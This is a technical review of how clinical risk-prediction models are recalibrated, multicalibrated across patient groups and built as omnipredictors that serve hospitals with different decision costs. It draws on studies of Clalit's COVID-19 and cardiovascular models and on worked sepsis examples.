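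Shrinkage gave a usable compromise, and so did the simple average, which counts every hospital equally. Shahid chose n₀ = 19 after examining results from the same hospitals, so others should not copy that value. The study also controls the share of a tumour that a model misses, not the accuracy of a predicted risk. Pooling patients would also let large hospitals determine the adjustment for everyone in a risk model, though it can still serve a large hospital badly. Under the study's pooled threshold, the model missed 15% of the tumour at a hospital with 382 patients, 30% of the total.

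### Whether to find the cause first

Swaminathan and colleagues argue against what they call reflexive recalibration, which means adjusting a model as soon as it proves miscalibrated without asking why. Their main example is a model that predicts whether cancer will return after surgery. One hospital develops it, a second finds it miscalibrated and recalibrates it, and the cause turns out to be that pathologists at the two hospitals assess tumours differently. The better model then depends on facts that the calibration plot does not contain:

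- If the developing hospital's method is the usual one, most other hospitals should use the original model.
- If the second hospital's method is the usual one, most should use the recalibrated model.
- If both methods are common, each hospital should choose the model that matches its own pathologists.
- If a third method is also common, hospitals that use it need another version.
- If the second hospital is about to adopt the developing hospital's method, even the second hospital should keep the original.

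They also object that "local" has no clear meaning. Patients in London may differ more from those in north-east England than from those in Paris, so correcting a model for a country or region may be no better than leaving it alone. They add that shifting the intercept of a heart disease model for one ethnic group in effect adds a coefficient for race, which most researchers would hesitate to do openly without a causal reason. By contrast, knowing why a model is miscalibrated can help hospitals that have no data of their own. Once researchers knew that clinics record a family history of prostate cancer more selectively than trials do, any clinic could choose a suitable model.

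The argument is stronger for a vendor or researcher who wants to pass a corrected model on to others than for a hospital that wants accurate risks for its own patients. In the first four cases, the recalibrated model is right for the second hospital as long as its pathologists keep their method, and the harm comes from using the model elsewhere. Recalibration hurts the hospital that did it only in the fifth case.

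Recalibration also harms a hospital's own patients when events are missing from its records. Before adjusting anything, a hospital should check a sample of charts and ask whether any relevant practice is about to change. Both checks are much quicker than a full causal investigation, which Swaminathan and colleagues concede may need expertise and data that a hospital lacks. They do not oppose recalibration once someone has considered the cause of the miscalibration, and they agree that even a partial explanation is useful.

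But while a hospital waits, clinicians keep acting on wrong risks. At Mount Sinai, the researchers did not know why the malnutrition model was miscalibrated, though they suggested that the patients may have changed since its development. The adjustment still worked for the following nine months, but without knowing the cause, the hospitals could not say how long it would keep working.

### When only retraining helps

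Even perfect recalibration leaves some losses. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) splits the excess loss from a model's decisions into two parts. The first comes from miscalibration, and a hospital can remove it by recalibrating or, if the calibration curve never falls, by moving the decision threshold. The second comes from patients who share a predicted risk but have different actual risks. No function of the score can separate these patients, so the hospital needs a model that uses the inputs better to reduce this loss.

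Let q be the event rate among patients with the same prediction and V the variance of their actual risks. The excess cost per patient that remains after recalibration is at most

½ × (C_FP + C_FN) × [√(V + (q − t)²) − |q − t|].

In the previous section's example, 900 patients with an actual risk of 8% and 100 with an actual risk of 28% all had a predicted risk of 10%. The variance of actual risk among these patients is 0.0036. The limit on the loss is equivalent to about 42 false alarms per 1,000 patients at Hospital B, where the actual loss was 40, and to 281 at Hospital A, where the actual loss was zero. The limit therefore shows only that a loss is possible.

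The loss also has a lower limit, which is zero in both cases but becomes positive when the variance is large or q is close to t. If q equals t, the loss is at least V × (C_FP + C_FN), so any variation in actual risk causes some loss. A hospital should therefore consider retraining when many of its patients have recalibrated risks near its threshold and those patients differ in actual risk. When most of the loss comes from patients on the wrong side of the threshold because of miscalibration, simple recalibration is enough.

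Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested these ideas on six language models that detect hate speech, using 14 datasets and 11 thresholds. Their estimate of the loss from miscalibration closely predicted how much isotonic regression would help, with a squared correlation of 0.88. The expected calibration error and similar measures predicted this improvement poorly.

Isotonic regression also did better than four other recalibration methods, including more elaborate recent ones, and was at least ten times faster. Only methods that used the model's inputs improved on it, such as retraining the model's last layer or training a second model on the inputs and the first model's predictions. One version of the second approach took about ten million times as much computing time as isotonic regression. These results come from text rather than patient records, and hospitals usually have far fewer labelled cases,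 so the gains from retraining could be smaller.

The researchers also tried a method between recalibration and retraining. It divides the cases into regions by their inputs and replaces each prediction with the event rate among cases in the same region with similar predictions. It improved the model less than retraining did but needed far fewer resources, and it can correct opposite errors in two groups, which a single adjustment would leave in place. It works well only if the regions are small enough not to hide differences between cases and large enough to give reliable event rates.

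## Multicalibration: correcting many patient groups at once

The model predicted a 10% risk both for the 100 patients from the earlier example whose actual risk was 28% and for 900 patients whose risk was 8%, so a single adjustment of the score cannot correct the predictions for both groups. Adjusting each group separately would correct them, but can leave errors in other groups that overlap with these two. Multicalibration requires a model to be calibrated in many overlapping groups. A simple algorithm can achieve this by adjusting the outputs of an existing model.

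### Calibration in every group

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced the definition. It starts from a collection of groups, each containing at least a share γ of all patients. The groups may overlap, and there may be a great many of them, such as every combination of four items in the record. A model is α-multicalibrated if, for every group S in the collection and every predicted risk r,

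r − α ≤ Pr[Y = 1 | p(x) = r and x is in S] ≤ r + α.

The definition exempts up to a share α of each group, because some predicted risks occur too rarely to check. In practice, analysts divide the risk scale into bands of width λ, such as 10 percentage points. For each group, they compare the average predicted risk with the event rate in each band, skipping bands that hold less than a share α × λ of the group.

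Multiaccuracy, a weaker standard, requires only that each group's average prediction match its event rate. The table shows what this standard can miss, using 1,000 patients, 250 in each row, and a model that predicts a 7% risk for everyone. An analyst first corrects the average predictions for younger and older patients, then those for women and men.

| | Actual risk | After correcting for age | After correcting for sex as well |
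|---|---|---|---|
| Younger women | 1% | 2% | 0% |
| Younger men | 3% | 2% | 4% |
| Older women | 9% | 12% | 10% |
| Older men | 15% | 12% | 14% |

The average predictions are now right for women, men, younger patients and older patients, but the prediction for each of the four combinations of sex and age is off by one point. Multicalibration on the same groups would check women with a prediction of 0% separately from women with a prediction of 10%, so it would detect these errors if the tolerance were below one point. Adding the four combinations to the collection of groups would also reveal them.

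A hospital can be one of the groups, since the place of treatment is recorded like age or sex. A model that knows the hospital can give different predictions to patients whose records are otherwise identical but whose risks differ between two hospitals, which can resolve the conflict described in the first section. All sites still share one function, with corrections for each. The collection of groups can also include combinations, such as dialysis patients at one hospital. A hospital that joins later is not in the collection, so the guarantee does not cover it.

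### Finding and shifting the errors

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with the model's predicted risks.
2. For each group and band, subtract the average predicted risk from the event rate.
3. If this gap is larger than α in either direction, add it to the predicted risk of every patient in that group and band. Replace any result below 0 with 0, and any result above 100% with 100%.
4. Return to step 2, because the shift has changed the averages of every other group these patients belong to and may have moved them into another band.
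5. Stop when no gap is larger than α.

At the end, the algorithm replaces the predictions in each band with their average. To score a new patient, the software applies the same shifts in the same order.

The table shows the algorithm's steps on the 100 patients with a risk of 28% and the 900 with a risk of 8%. The collection has two groups, all patients and patients on dialysis, and α is one percentage point. Squared error is the average of (q − p)² over all 1,000 patients.

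| Patients checked | Predicted risk | Event rate | Shift | Squared error afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 10% | 10% | None | 0.00360 |
| The 100 on dialysis | 10% | 28% | +18 points | 0.00036 |
| All patients still at 10% (900) | 10% | 8% | −2 points | 0 |

No one had to name the 900 as a group, because their error became visible when the dialysis patients moved to another band. Hospital B now acts only on the 100 and avoids the loss calculated earlier. Hospital A still correctly acts on everyone.

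### Why the algorithm stops

Take one shift, and let w be the share of all patients it affects and g the gap. Among these patients, the average of q − p is g. The shift changes each patient's squared error from (q − p)² to (q − p − g)², a reduction of

2g × (q − p) − g².

The average of this is 2g² − g² = g², so the squared error over all patients falls by w × g². Limiting predictions to between 0 and 100% can reduce the error further but never increase it, because the actual risk is always within that range.

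Every shift corrects a gap larger than α and affects at least a share α × λ × γ of all patients, so it lowers the squared error by more than α³ × λ × γ. The error cannot start above 1 or fall below 0, so the algorithm stops after at most 1 / (α³ × λ × γ) shifts. In the example, the shifts lowered the error by 0.1 × 0.18² = 0.00324 and 0.9 × 0.02² = 0.00036, which add up to the starting error. The limit is very loose, since with bands of 10 points it is 100 million shifts in this example and the algorithm needed two.

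Multicalibration therefore improves accuracy with each correction, unlike the penalties for unequal error rates, which reduced net benefit in every group. But the proof assumes that g is the true gap, and a hospital can only estimate it from outcomes. If a group's predictions were already right and a gap g appeared by chance, shifting them by g would raise the squared error by w × g².

The risk of such mistakes grows because the algorithm uses the same patients repeatedly to choose its next correction. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reduce this risk with a technique from privacy research. The algorithm submits its current estimate for a group, and a separate procedure returns a slightly randomised event rate only if that estimate is clearly wrong.

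### The COVID-19 model at Clalit

Clalit Health Services, which insures more than half of Israel's population, used group corrections in March 2020, when it had no COVID-19 outcomes. In *Developing a COVID-19 mortality risk prediction model*, Barda, Riesel and colleagues (2020) first built a model of severe respiratory infection and sepsis from the records of about a million members. They then adjusted its predictions until the average for each age group and each sex was within one percentage point of the COVID-19 death rate reported from China, after allowing for differences between the two populations. The researchers call this multicalibration, but it was multiaccuracy because it matched only group averages.

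They later tested the model on 4,179 members with COVID-19, of whom 143 died. The AUROC was 0.943. At a threshold of 5%, the model flagged 15% of patients, including 88% of those who died. The list of risk factors from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention flagged 40% of the same patients, including 98% of those who died. At Hospital A's exchange rate, the net benefit is about 24 per 1,000 patients for the model and 14 for the list.

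The adjusted predictions were also much closer to the observed death rates than the original ones, which were too low. This is weak evidence for correcting by group, because the original model predicted a different event, so a single upward shift for everyone might have removed much of the error. The method also depends on the quality of the published rates. The researchers had planned to correct for chronic illnesses too, but dropped the plan because of doubts about the Chinese data.

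### Correcting established models

A later study is a better test because Clalit had outcomes for every group. In *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration*, Barda, Yona and colleagues (2021) examined the Pooled Cohort Equations, which predict heart attacks and strokes, in 1,021,041 patients, and FRAX, which predicts fractures, in 1,116,324. They formed groups from combinations of age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history. Both models were well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated in many groups.

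After correction, the variance of the groups' average errors fell by 98.8% for the Pooled Cohort Equations and by 94.3% for FRAX. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, fell by about 89% and 76%. According to the review *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*, every group had at least 5,000 patients. The researchers fitted the corrections on 70% of the patients and tested them on the rest, but not at another institution.

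Kapash, Barda and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models*, tested whether such corrections still work when the population changes. They corrected models for combinations of traits such as age, gender and socioeconomic status, then applied them in one experiment to patients from a different place and time, and in another to a population changed by migration. Averaged over the two experiments, the corrections reduced the mean calibration error in the new population by 71.8%. This is encouraging for a vendor that wants to send group corrections to new customers. But the result covers only group averages and two kinds of population change, and it would not carry over to a hospital that records the event differently.

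### Tolerances for rare events

A fixed tolerance protects low-risk patients less, because the same error is a larger fraction of their risk. La Cava, Lett and Wan (2022), in *Proportional Multicalibration*, point out that a tolerance of five points allows an error of up to about 6% of the actual risk for a group with a predicted risk of 90%, and up to 20% for a group with a predicted risk of 30%. The problem is worse for sepsis, where even a one-point tolerance would allow two groups with a predicted risk of 3% to have actual risks of 2% and 4%, a twofold difference.

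They propose limiting the error to a fraction α of each group's event rate. The algorithm is the same except that it shifts a group's predictions when the gap exceeds α times the event rate and skips bands where the event is very rare.

Another reason to prefer the proportional rule is that a vendor could promise all its customers the same maximum loss from miscalibration in any group, even without knowing their thresholds. Because C_FP + C_FN equals C_FP / t, the excess cost of a wrong decision, measured in false alarms, is |q − t| / t per patient. A fixed tolerance of one point limits this to 0.05 at Hospital B and 0.20 at Hospital A. The proportional rule limits it to α / (1 − α) at every threshold, or about 0.11 for an α of 10%.

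La Cava and colleagues tested the method on predictions of which emergency patients would be admitted, and found that it controlled several measures of group calibration with almost no loss in classification performance.

### Combinations of race, ethnicity and gender

In *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025) tested whether the collection of groups needs to include combinations of traits or only single traits. They used 160,016 emergency visits to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center and 22,222 to Boston Children's Hospital, and trained separate models at each. They set the tolerance at one percentage point and corrected groups as small as 0.1% of visits. They repeated the experiment on 100 random splits of the data, fitting on half and testing on the other half. The table shows the average expected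 calibration error (ECE) across groups defined by combinations of traits.

| Groups in the collection | Beth Israel | Boston Children's |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.083 | 0.111 |
| Each trait separately | 0.074 | 0.086 |
| Combinations of traits | 0.065 | 0.080 |

Correcting the combinations helped most at both hospitals, and the AUROC stayed within 0.01 of the original. But an average error of 6.5 points is much larger than the one-point tolerance the algorithm had enforced on the patients used for fitting, so some of the corrections probably fitted noise.

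The measurement is also noisy. American Indian or Alaska Native men made up about 0.1% of visits at Beth Israel, or roughly 80 in each half of the data. If those 80 visits were spread evenly over ten bands, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.11. The ECE for these men was 0.119 with separate traits and 0.097 with combinations, so the study gives little evidence of how well calibrated the model was for them.

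### When ordinary training is enough

Multicalibration is often unnecessary. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) compared it with ordinary training and simple recalibration on five tabular, two text and two image datasets. They ran multicalibration algorithms more than 40,000 times on the tabular data alone, with 10 to 20 overlapping groups per dataset.

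The table shows results for MEPS, a US survey on the use of medical care. Each figure is the calibration error in the worst group, measured with a smoothed version of the ECE. The last column gives results for the original algorithm with the best settings found.

| Model | No correction | Isotonic regression | Multicalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.097 | 0.104 |
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.104 |
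| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.122 | 0.104 |
| Decision tree | 0.166 | 0.186 | 0.104 |

Multicalibration did not help the models that were already well calibrated. It greatly improved naive Bayes, a simple method that tends to give extreme probabilities, but isotonic regression improved it almost as much. The last column is identical for every model, apparently because the best setting used all the data for the correction and none to train the original model. That setting also lowered the accuracy of logistic regression from 86.6% to 83.5%.

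Holding back data for the correction was a general problem. A neural network trained on mortgage records had the lowest error for its worst group when the researchers reserved 40% of the data, but the highest accuracy when they reserved 10%. Reusing the training data instead sometimes worked, but on credit records it raised the worst group's error by 0.05 to 0.1. The algorithms were also very sensitive to their settings, so finding good settings could take hours.

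Results were better for large models of images and text, where multicalibration reduced the worst group's error in five of six cases. The biggest drop, from 0.07 to 0.02, was for a model that analysed images of lymph node tissue. Isotonic regression also helped in four of the six. Hansen and colleagues therefore recommend trying isotonic regression first and checking whether the worst group's error is acceptable.

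A clinical comparison of training methods gives similar evidence. In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2022) predicted death, long hospital stays and readmission in five tasks from three databases of patient records. They compared ordinary training on all patients with separate models for each group, samples balanced between groups, and methods that optimise results for the worst group. With few exceptions, none of the alternatives did better than ordinary training for any group. They conclude that improving results for a group may require more patients or better measurements.

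They did not test multicalibration, and some miscalibration remained for it to correct. In the largest database, the model predicting in-hospital death had a calibration error of 0.27 percentage points overall and 0.65 for Black patients. An error of 0.65 points is small in absolute terms, but it is about a third of those patients' 2% death rate.

In both comparisons, the models were trained and tested on the same populations, whereas a hospital that buys a model gets one trained mostly on other hospitals' patients. Clalit used two such models, the Pooled Cohort Equations and FRAX, and multicalibration helped even though overall calibration was good. The case for multicalibration is therefore stronger for an imported model than for one that a hospital trains on its own large dataset. In either case, the hospital should check calibration in each group after ordinary recalibration before it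 tries multicalibration.

### Corrections without a list of groups

The original algorithm needs someone to list the groups. *MCGRAD* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method used at Meta that needs only a list of features, such as age and location. It trains a set of small decision trees on the features and the model's current predictions, and uses them to correct those predictions. A branch of a tree might contain patients over 75 with a predicted risk between 10% and 15%, so the trees can find miscalibrated groups and risk bands without anyone specifying them. The method then repeats the process with the updated predictions, because each correction can create new errors. It stops when accuracy on held-out data no longer improves, so it can leave a good model unchanged.

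On 11 public datasets, MCGrad reduced the researchers' measure of multicalibration error by an average of 56%. The measure is the strongest statistical evidence of miscalibration in any group, so it tends to be larger in large datasets and does not directly show how wrong the predicted risks are. On MEPS, the only dataset about use of medical care, the reduction was only 2.8%. MEPS was also the smallest dataset, with 11,079 records, and its original model showed little miscalibration.

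The method is fast enough for routine use. With 1,000 groups, it took about 20 microseconds per prediction, compared with about 5,000 for the original algorithm. Tax and colleagues evaluated it on 147 models in use at Meta. In live comparisons, it did significantly better than Platt scaling on 24 of 27 models. They describe none of the 147 as clinical, and few hospitals have as much data as Meta.

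A method that learns the groups can still find only those that can be identified from the record. No method can protect every conceivable group, because "patients for whom the model was wrong" is also a group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that finding a miscalibrated group is, in general, as hard as a well-known learning problem: finding a rule that does slightly better than chance when no available rule fits the data well. For some families of groups, there may be no method much faster than checking them one by one.

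### How many patients it takes

Work from 2026 has largely settled how many patients multicalibration needs in the worst case. Okoroafor (2026) reports in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* that the number grows as 1/ε³, where ε is the error allowed in any group, summed over all predicted risks and weighted by the number of patients. Halving the error takes eight times as many patients. The known guarantees for earlier algorithms that search for groups instead of listing them grew as 1/ε⁷ or faster, so under those guarantees halving the error takes at least 128 times as many.

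Adding groups is much cheaper than reducing the error. Okoroafor cites a result by Noarov and Roth that, for a list of groups, the requirement is roughly

1/ε³ + log(number of groups) / ε².

If ε is 0.01 and constants are ignored, the first term is 1,000,000. The second term is about 69,000 for 1,000 groups and 138,000 for a million groups. A vendor that has enough data to correct a few groups accurately can therefore add many more.

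It may be impossible to list every group in a learned family, such as small decision trees. Okoroafor gives an algorithm that searches the family with an ordinary learning method and needs about d / ε³ patients, where d is the family's VC dimension, a measure of its flexibility. When d is large, any algorithm that searches this way needs about as many patients. Okoroafor also proves that, for some families, calculating the error of an existing model is computationally harder than learning a multicalibrated one.

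Small groups are harder to calibrate because, for a given gap, ε is proportional to the group's share of patients. An 18-point gap in a tenth of all patients, as in the dialysis example, corresponds to an ε of about 0.04, for which 1/ε³ is about 20,000. The same gap in 1% of patients would make ε ten times smaller and 1/ε³ 1,000 times larger.

These worst-case figures cover every possible population. Finding a large error in a group specified in advance takes far fewer patients. An 18-point gap stands out in 100 dialysis patients, whose event rate would vary by about 4.5 points by chance. But to measure an event rate of 8% to within one point, a hospital would need about 2,900 patients in that group and band. With a one-point tolerance and only a few hundred patients, the algorithm would correct errors that aren't there. This is why the studies set minimum group sizes, such as 0.1% of visits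 in Lett and colleagues' study and 5,000 patients at Clalit.

### Pooling data from many hospitals

The same limits apply when hospitals are the groups. If the 731 hospitals that use Epic's sepsis model were all the same size, each would have 0.14% of the patients. With a minimum group size of 0.1% of patients, many small hospitals would get no correction of their own, and those just above the minimum would have too few patients in the higher risk bands for a reliable correction. If 1% of the 11,215 encounters at Mass General Brigham's two critical access hospitals had predicted risks between 20% and 30%, the event rate in that band would vary by about four points by chance. A vendor could instead group all critical access hospitals together, which would correct the errors they share but leave the differences between them.

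Each of these corrections requires someone to collect predictions and outcomes from all the hospitals, using the same definition of the event. None of the clinical studies described here did this. Clalit is a single organisation, and Lett and colleagues corrected their two hospitals separately. These studies therefore did not test whether treating hospitals as groups helps.

Missing diagnoses can distort these corrections just as they distort recalibration at a single hospital. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues state that multicalibration does not address unfair data. A vendor would therefore need chart checks at every site. These checks would need to be most careful at the sites with the fewest patients, because a few missed cases can change their event rates substantially.

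## One predictor for many cost functions: omniprediction

Recalibration cannot improve how a model ranks patients, and the ranking that works best for one hospital's costs may work badly for another's. Omniprediction aims to learn one set of predicted risks that works for every hospital, without knowing their costs during training.

### When two hospitals need different scores

*Omnipredictors* gives an example in which a patient's risk is x1 / (x1 + x2), where x1 and x2 are two measurements. Suppose both lie between 0 and 1. (In the paper they start at 0.1, so no risk is below 9% and Hospital A would act on everyone.) Hospital A, with its 5% threshold, should act when x2 is less than 19 × x1, and Hospital B, with its 20% threshold, when x2 is less than 4 × x1.

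Many risk models reduce the record to a linear score, a weighted sum of the measurements. A cutoff on this score is a straight line separating the patients who trigger an alert from those who do not. Changing the cutoff shifts the line without changing its slope. The two hospitals need lines with slopes of 19 and 4, so no single linear score gives both the right alerts.

| Patient | x1 | x2 | Actual risk | 19 × x1 − x2 | 4 × x1 − x2 |
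|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 10% | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 2.4% | −0.21 | −0.36 |

With a cutoff of zero, the first score is perfect for Hospital A, which should act on patients 1 and 2. But it ranks patient 2 above patient 1, and Hospital B should act only on patient 1. The second score is perfect for Hospital B but ranks patient 3 above patient 2, and Hospital A should act on patient 2 but not patient 3. Platt scaling and isotonic regression cannot correct either score, because neither method reverses the order of two patients.

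The difficulty comes from the form of the model, not from the hospitals' costs. The odds in this example are x1 / x2, so a logistic regression on the logarithms of the measurements would fit perfectly and serve both hospitals. But developers rarely know the right form in advance, and with dozens of inputs they cannot find it by plotting the data.

*Omniprediction with the Minimum Number of Linear Scores* (Bateni, Hadizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves that one linear score is always enough for matching losses, a family that includes the log loss used to fit logistic regression. That score, with one non-decreasing conversion to a probability, does at least as well on every loss in the family as any linear model whose weights are within the same limit. The proof's conditions exclude the loss from a fixed alert threshold, which jumps at the threshold instead of changing gradually, so the result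 does not resolve the conflict between Hospitals A and B.

### What an omnipredictor guarantees

Let ℓ(a, y) be the cost of action a when the outcome is y. A hospital that receives a predicted risk p chooses the action that would be cheapest if p were correct:

k(p) = the action a that minimises p × ℓ(a, 1) + (1 − p) × ℓ(a, 0).

This is the post-processing function. For an alert, it is the familiar rule of acting when p exceeds C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN). The hospital can compute it from its costs, without patient data or further training.

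The definition also needs a comparison class C, a collection of rival rules that each turn a patient's record directly into an action. One example is every rule that alerts when some linear score passes some cutoff. A predictor p is an omnipredictor for a family of losses and a class C, with tolerance ε, if for every loss ℓ in the family and every rule c in C,

average of ℓ(k(p(x)), y) ≤ average of ℓ(c(x), y) + ε.

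The best rival can be different for each loss, while p stays the same. In the example with two measurements, an omnipredictor would have to do nearly as well as the first score at Hospital A and the second at Hospital B. It could not be a linear score.

The true risk satisfies the definition for every loss and every comparison class, but learning it is usually infeasible. Gibbs and Tibshirani show that if C contains every possible rule, the worst excess loss over proper losses between 0 and 1 is at most twice the average error in the predicted risks, and at least the square of that error divided by 210. A vendor would therefore have to estimate the true risk itself. If it can assume only that risk changes gradually with ten inputs, halving the average error can take about 4,000 times as many patients. With a comparison class of limited flexibility, halving the tolerance takes about four times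 as many, the same as when training for a single loss.

### Why calibration and multiaccuracy are enough

Multiaccuracy, which the previous section described as a correct average in every group, has a more general definition. For a collection of functions c of the patient's record, a predictor is multiaccurate with tolerance τ if

|average of c(x) × (y − p(x))| ≤ τ for every c in the collection.

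If c is 1 for patients in a group and 0 for everyone else, this limits the difference between the group's predicted and actual numbers of events to τ times the total number of patients. If the group makes up a tenth of patients, its average prediction can therefore be wrong by up to 10τ.

The proof that calibration and multiaccuracy produce an omnipredictor uses a second, simulated set of outcomes, in which each patient's outcome is 1 with probability p(x).

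1. In the simulated data, p is exactly right, so acting on it is at least as cheap as following any rival rule, whatever the loss.
2. If p is calibrated, the hospital's own decisions cost the same on average in the real data as in the simulated data.
3. If p is multiaccurate for the right functions, each rival rule also costs about the same in both.
4. Acting on p is therefore about as cheap as any rival in the real data too.

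Steps 2 and 3 both rest on one formula. For any rule that takes action a(x), the real average cost minus the simulated one is

average of (y − p(x)) × [ℓ(a(x), 1) − ℓ(a(x), 0)].

In step 2, the action depends only on p, and calibration means that y − p averages zero among patients with the same p. In step 3, the action depends on the record in other ways, so the proof requires multiaccuracy. For alerts, the bracket equals −C_FP if the rule alerts and C_FN if it does not. The formula therefore involves only two differences between predicted and actual events, one among all patients and one among the patients the rival rule would flag. The costs only multiply these differences, so if both are zero, the guarantee holds at every cost ratio.

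The 1,000 patients with a predicted risk of 10% show why calibration alone is not enough. The 100 on dialysis had a risk of 28%, and the rest had a risk of 8%. Hospital B counts a missed case as four false alarms. It acts on none of these patients and misses 100 cases, for a total of 400. The model predicts that alerting only on dialysis patients would produce 90 false alarms and 90 missed cases, for a total of 450, which is worse than alerting on no one. That rule actually produces 72 false alarms and 72 missed cases, for a total of 360. The prediction is wrong because the model expects 10 events among the dialysis patients, and 28 occur.

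Multiaccuracy alone is not enough either. *Agnostic Learning, Multicalibration, and Omniprediction* (Kanade, 2026) gives an example that can be adapted to a hospital. Patients have three yes-or-no findings, all eight combinations are equally common, and a patient has the condition if at least two findings are present. A model applies this rule but reverses the third finding. Its average prediction is correct in every group defined by the first two findings, because its errors cancel out. Yet it is wrong for half of all patients, while a rule that alerts only when the first two findings are both present is wrong for a quarter. A calibration check reveals the problem, since half of the patients with a predicted risk of 100% have the condition, and so do half of those with a predicted risk of 0%.

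An algorithm can meet both conditions by alternating between correcting the averages and recalibrating, which is simpler than the full multicalibration algorithm. For proper losses between 0 and 1, the tolerance ε is at most the multiaccuracy error plus the expected calibration error. However, Gibbs and Tibshirani prove that this combined error cannot generally shrink faster than n^(−2/5), where n is the number of patients, so halving it takes at least 5.7 times as many patients. Methods that aim directly at omniprediction need only four times as many to halve their error, because they do not have to make every individual predicted risk reliable.

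### Panprediction: any group with any costs

An omnipredictor guarantees good decisions on average over all the patients in the data, so decisions at a small hospital could still be poor. *Panprediction* (Balakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to groups within the data. Its motivating example is a health system in which intensive care doctors, discharge planners and actuaries use the same predicted risks for different purposes and for different, overlapping groups of patients.

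A panpredictor satisfies, for every loss ℓ, every group g and every rule c,

average of ℓ(k(p(x)), y) in g ≤ average of ℓ(c(x), y) in g + ε / √(share of patients in g).

This is the closest formal match to the problem of many hospitals with many costs. If each hospital is a group, then for any costs a hospital might choose, the condition compares the shared model with the best rule in the class for that hospital and those costs. As with multicalibration, groups can be smaller than a hospital, and the model must have the hospital as an input.

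Balakrishnan and colleagues show that a property called step calibration is enough. For every group g, every rival score c and every pair of cutoffs v and w,

|average in g of (y − p(x)), counting only patients with p(x) ≤ v and c(x) ≤ w| ≤ ε / √(share of patients in g),

where the average divides by all the patients in g. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, and 800 of them have a predicted risk of 5% or less. If the model predicts 12 events among the 800 and 15 occur, the step error at that cutoff is 3 / 1,000, or 0.003.

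Setting w to its maximum removes the rival score from the condition and leaves a form of calibration. Setting v to its maximum leaves multiaccuracy. Step calibration is weaker than ordinary calibration because errors at nearby predicted risks can cancel out, but a hospital with a single threshold needs only the totals on each side of it to be right. The cutoff calibration error described earlier uses the same kind of total. Almost any loss can be built from such steps, so the algorithm can cover infinitely many losses with almost no extra data.

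### What a small hospital gets

The tolerance grows as a hospital's share of the data shrinks, because estimates from fewer patients are noisier. A hospital with 1% of the patients has estimates about ten times as noisy as those from the whole dataset, so its tolerance is 10ε. For one of 731 equally large hospitals, the tolerance is 27ε.

Up to constant and logarithmic factors, a panpredictor's guarantee for a hospital is no better than what the hospital could get by learning a rule from its own patients. Pooling may help a great deal in practice when hospitals resemble each other, but the theorem does not assume that they do. The benefit of the theorem is that one function can achieve this guarantee for every hospital and every cost ratio at once.

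As with multicalibration, adding groups of a given size requires few extra patients, but reducing ε requires many more. The method of Balakrishnan and colleagues needs about 1/ε² patients if the predictor may be randomised and about 1/ε³ if it must be deterministic.

A randomised predictor picks one of many models at random each time it scores a patient. Noarov and Roth (2026) object in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* that this complicates auditing and that two identical patients can get different predictions, as with the random rounding described earlier.

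Fixing the random draws once usually solves the problem, but it fails when many patients have identical records. Suppose half of all patients share one record and never have the event, while the other half share another record and always have it. For each patient in the first group, a randomised model predicts a risk of 1/3 with probability 2/3, and a risk of 2/3 otherwise. For the second group, it swaps these probabilities. The model is perfectly calibrated, because the event occurs in a third of patients with a prediction of 1/3 and two-thirds of those with a prediction of 2/3. If a developer instead fixes one of these two predictions for each record, the calibration error is at least 1/6.

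Noarov and Roth's algorithm counts how often each record occurs and limits the predictions for common records to a narrow range around their observed event rate. It can then fix the random draws without losing accuracy. Their deterministic omnipredictors need about 1/ε² patients, the best possible rate, which previously required random predictions. For panprediction, the number of patients needed is also inversely proportional to the smallest group's share.

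The table shows what these rates imply for sepsis. Suppose a missed case has a cost of 1 and 3% of patients have sepsis, so never alerting has an average cost of 0.03 per patient. A hospital with 1% of the patients wants a tolerance of 0.003, a tenth of that, so ε must be 0.0003. The figures leave out constants, logarithmic factors and the flexibility of the comparison class.

| Method | Patients needed | With ε = 0.0003 |
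|---|---|---|
| Randomised, Balakrishnan and colleagues | 1/ε² | 11 million |
| Deterministic, Balakrishnan and colleagues | 1/ε³ | 37 billion |
| Deterministic, Noarov and Roth | 1/(ε² × smallest share) | 1.1 billion |

The first row corresponds to about 111,000 patients at the small hospital itself. The two critical access hospitals at Mass General Brigham would take about four and a half years to see that many between them. These numbers are enough even in the worst case, and a good model may do well with far fewer. But no vendor could use the theorems to give a small hospital a meaningful guarantee about a rare event.

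### An omnipredictor can be wrong on average

Calibration and multiaccuracy are sufficient for omniprediction, but not necessary. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026), in *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction*, prove that an omnipredictor's average prediction can even differ from the true average risk.

Suppose 1,000 patients have several yes-or-no findings, all combinations are equally common, and a patient has the event exactly when the number of positive findings is odd. The comparison class contains only rules that use one finding. Half of the patients with any given finding have the event, and so do half of those without it, so no rule in the class does better than treating everyone alike. A model that predicts 50% for every patient is therefore an omnipredictor for this class.

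If we raise the prediction to 100% for the 500 patients who will have the event and leave the other 500 at 50%, the new model is still an omnipredictor, because moving a prediction towards the truth never makes a decision worse. But it predicts 750 events and only 500 occur. The alerts at our two hospitals don't change, because both still act on everyone.

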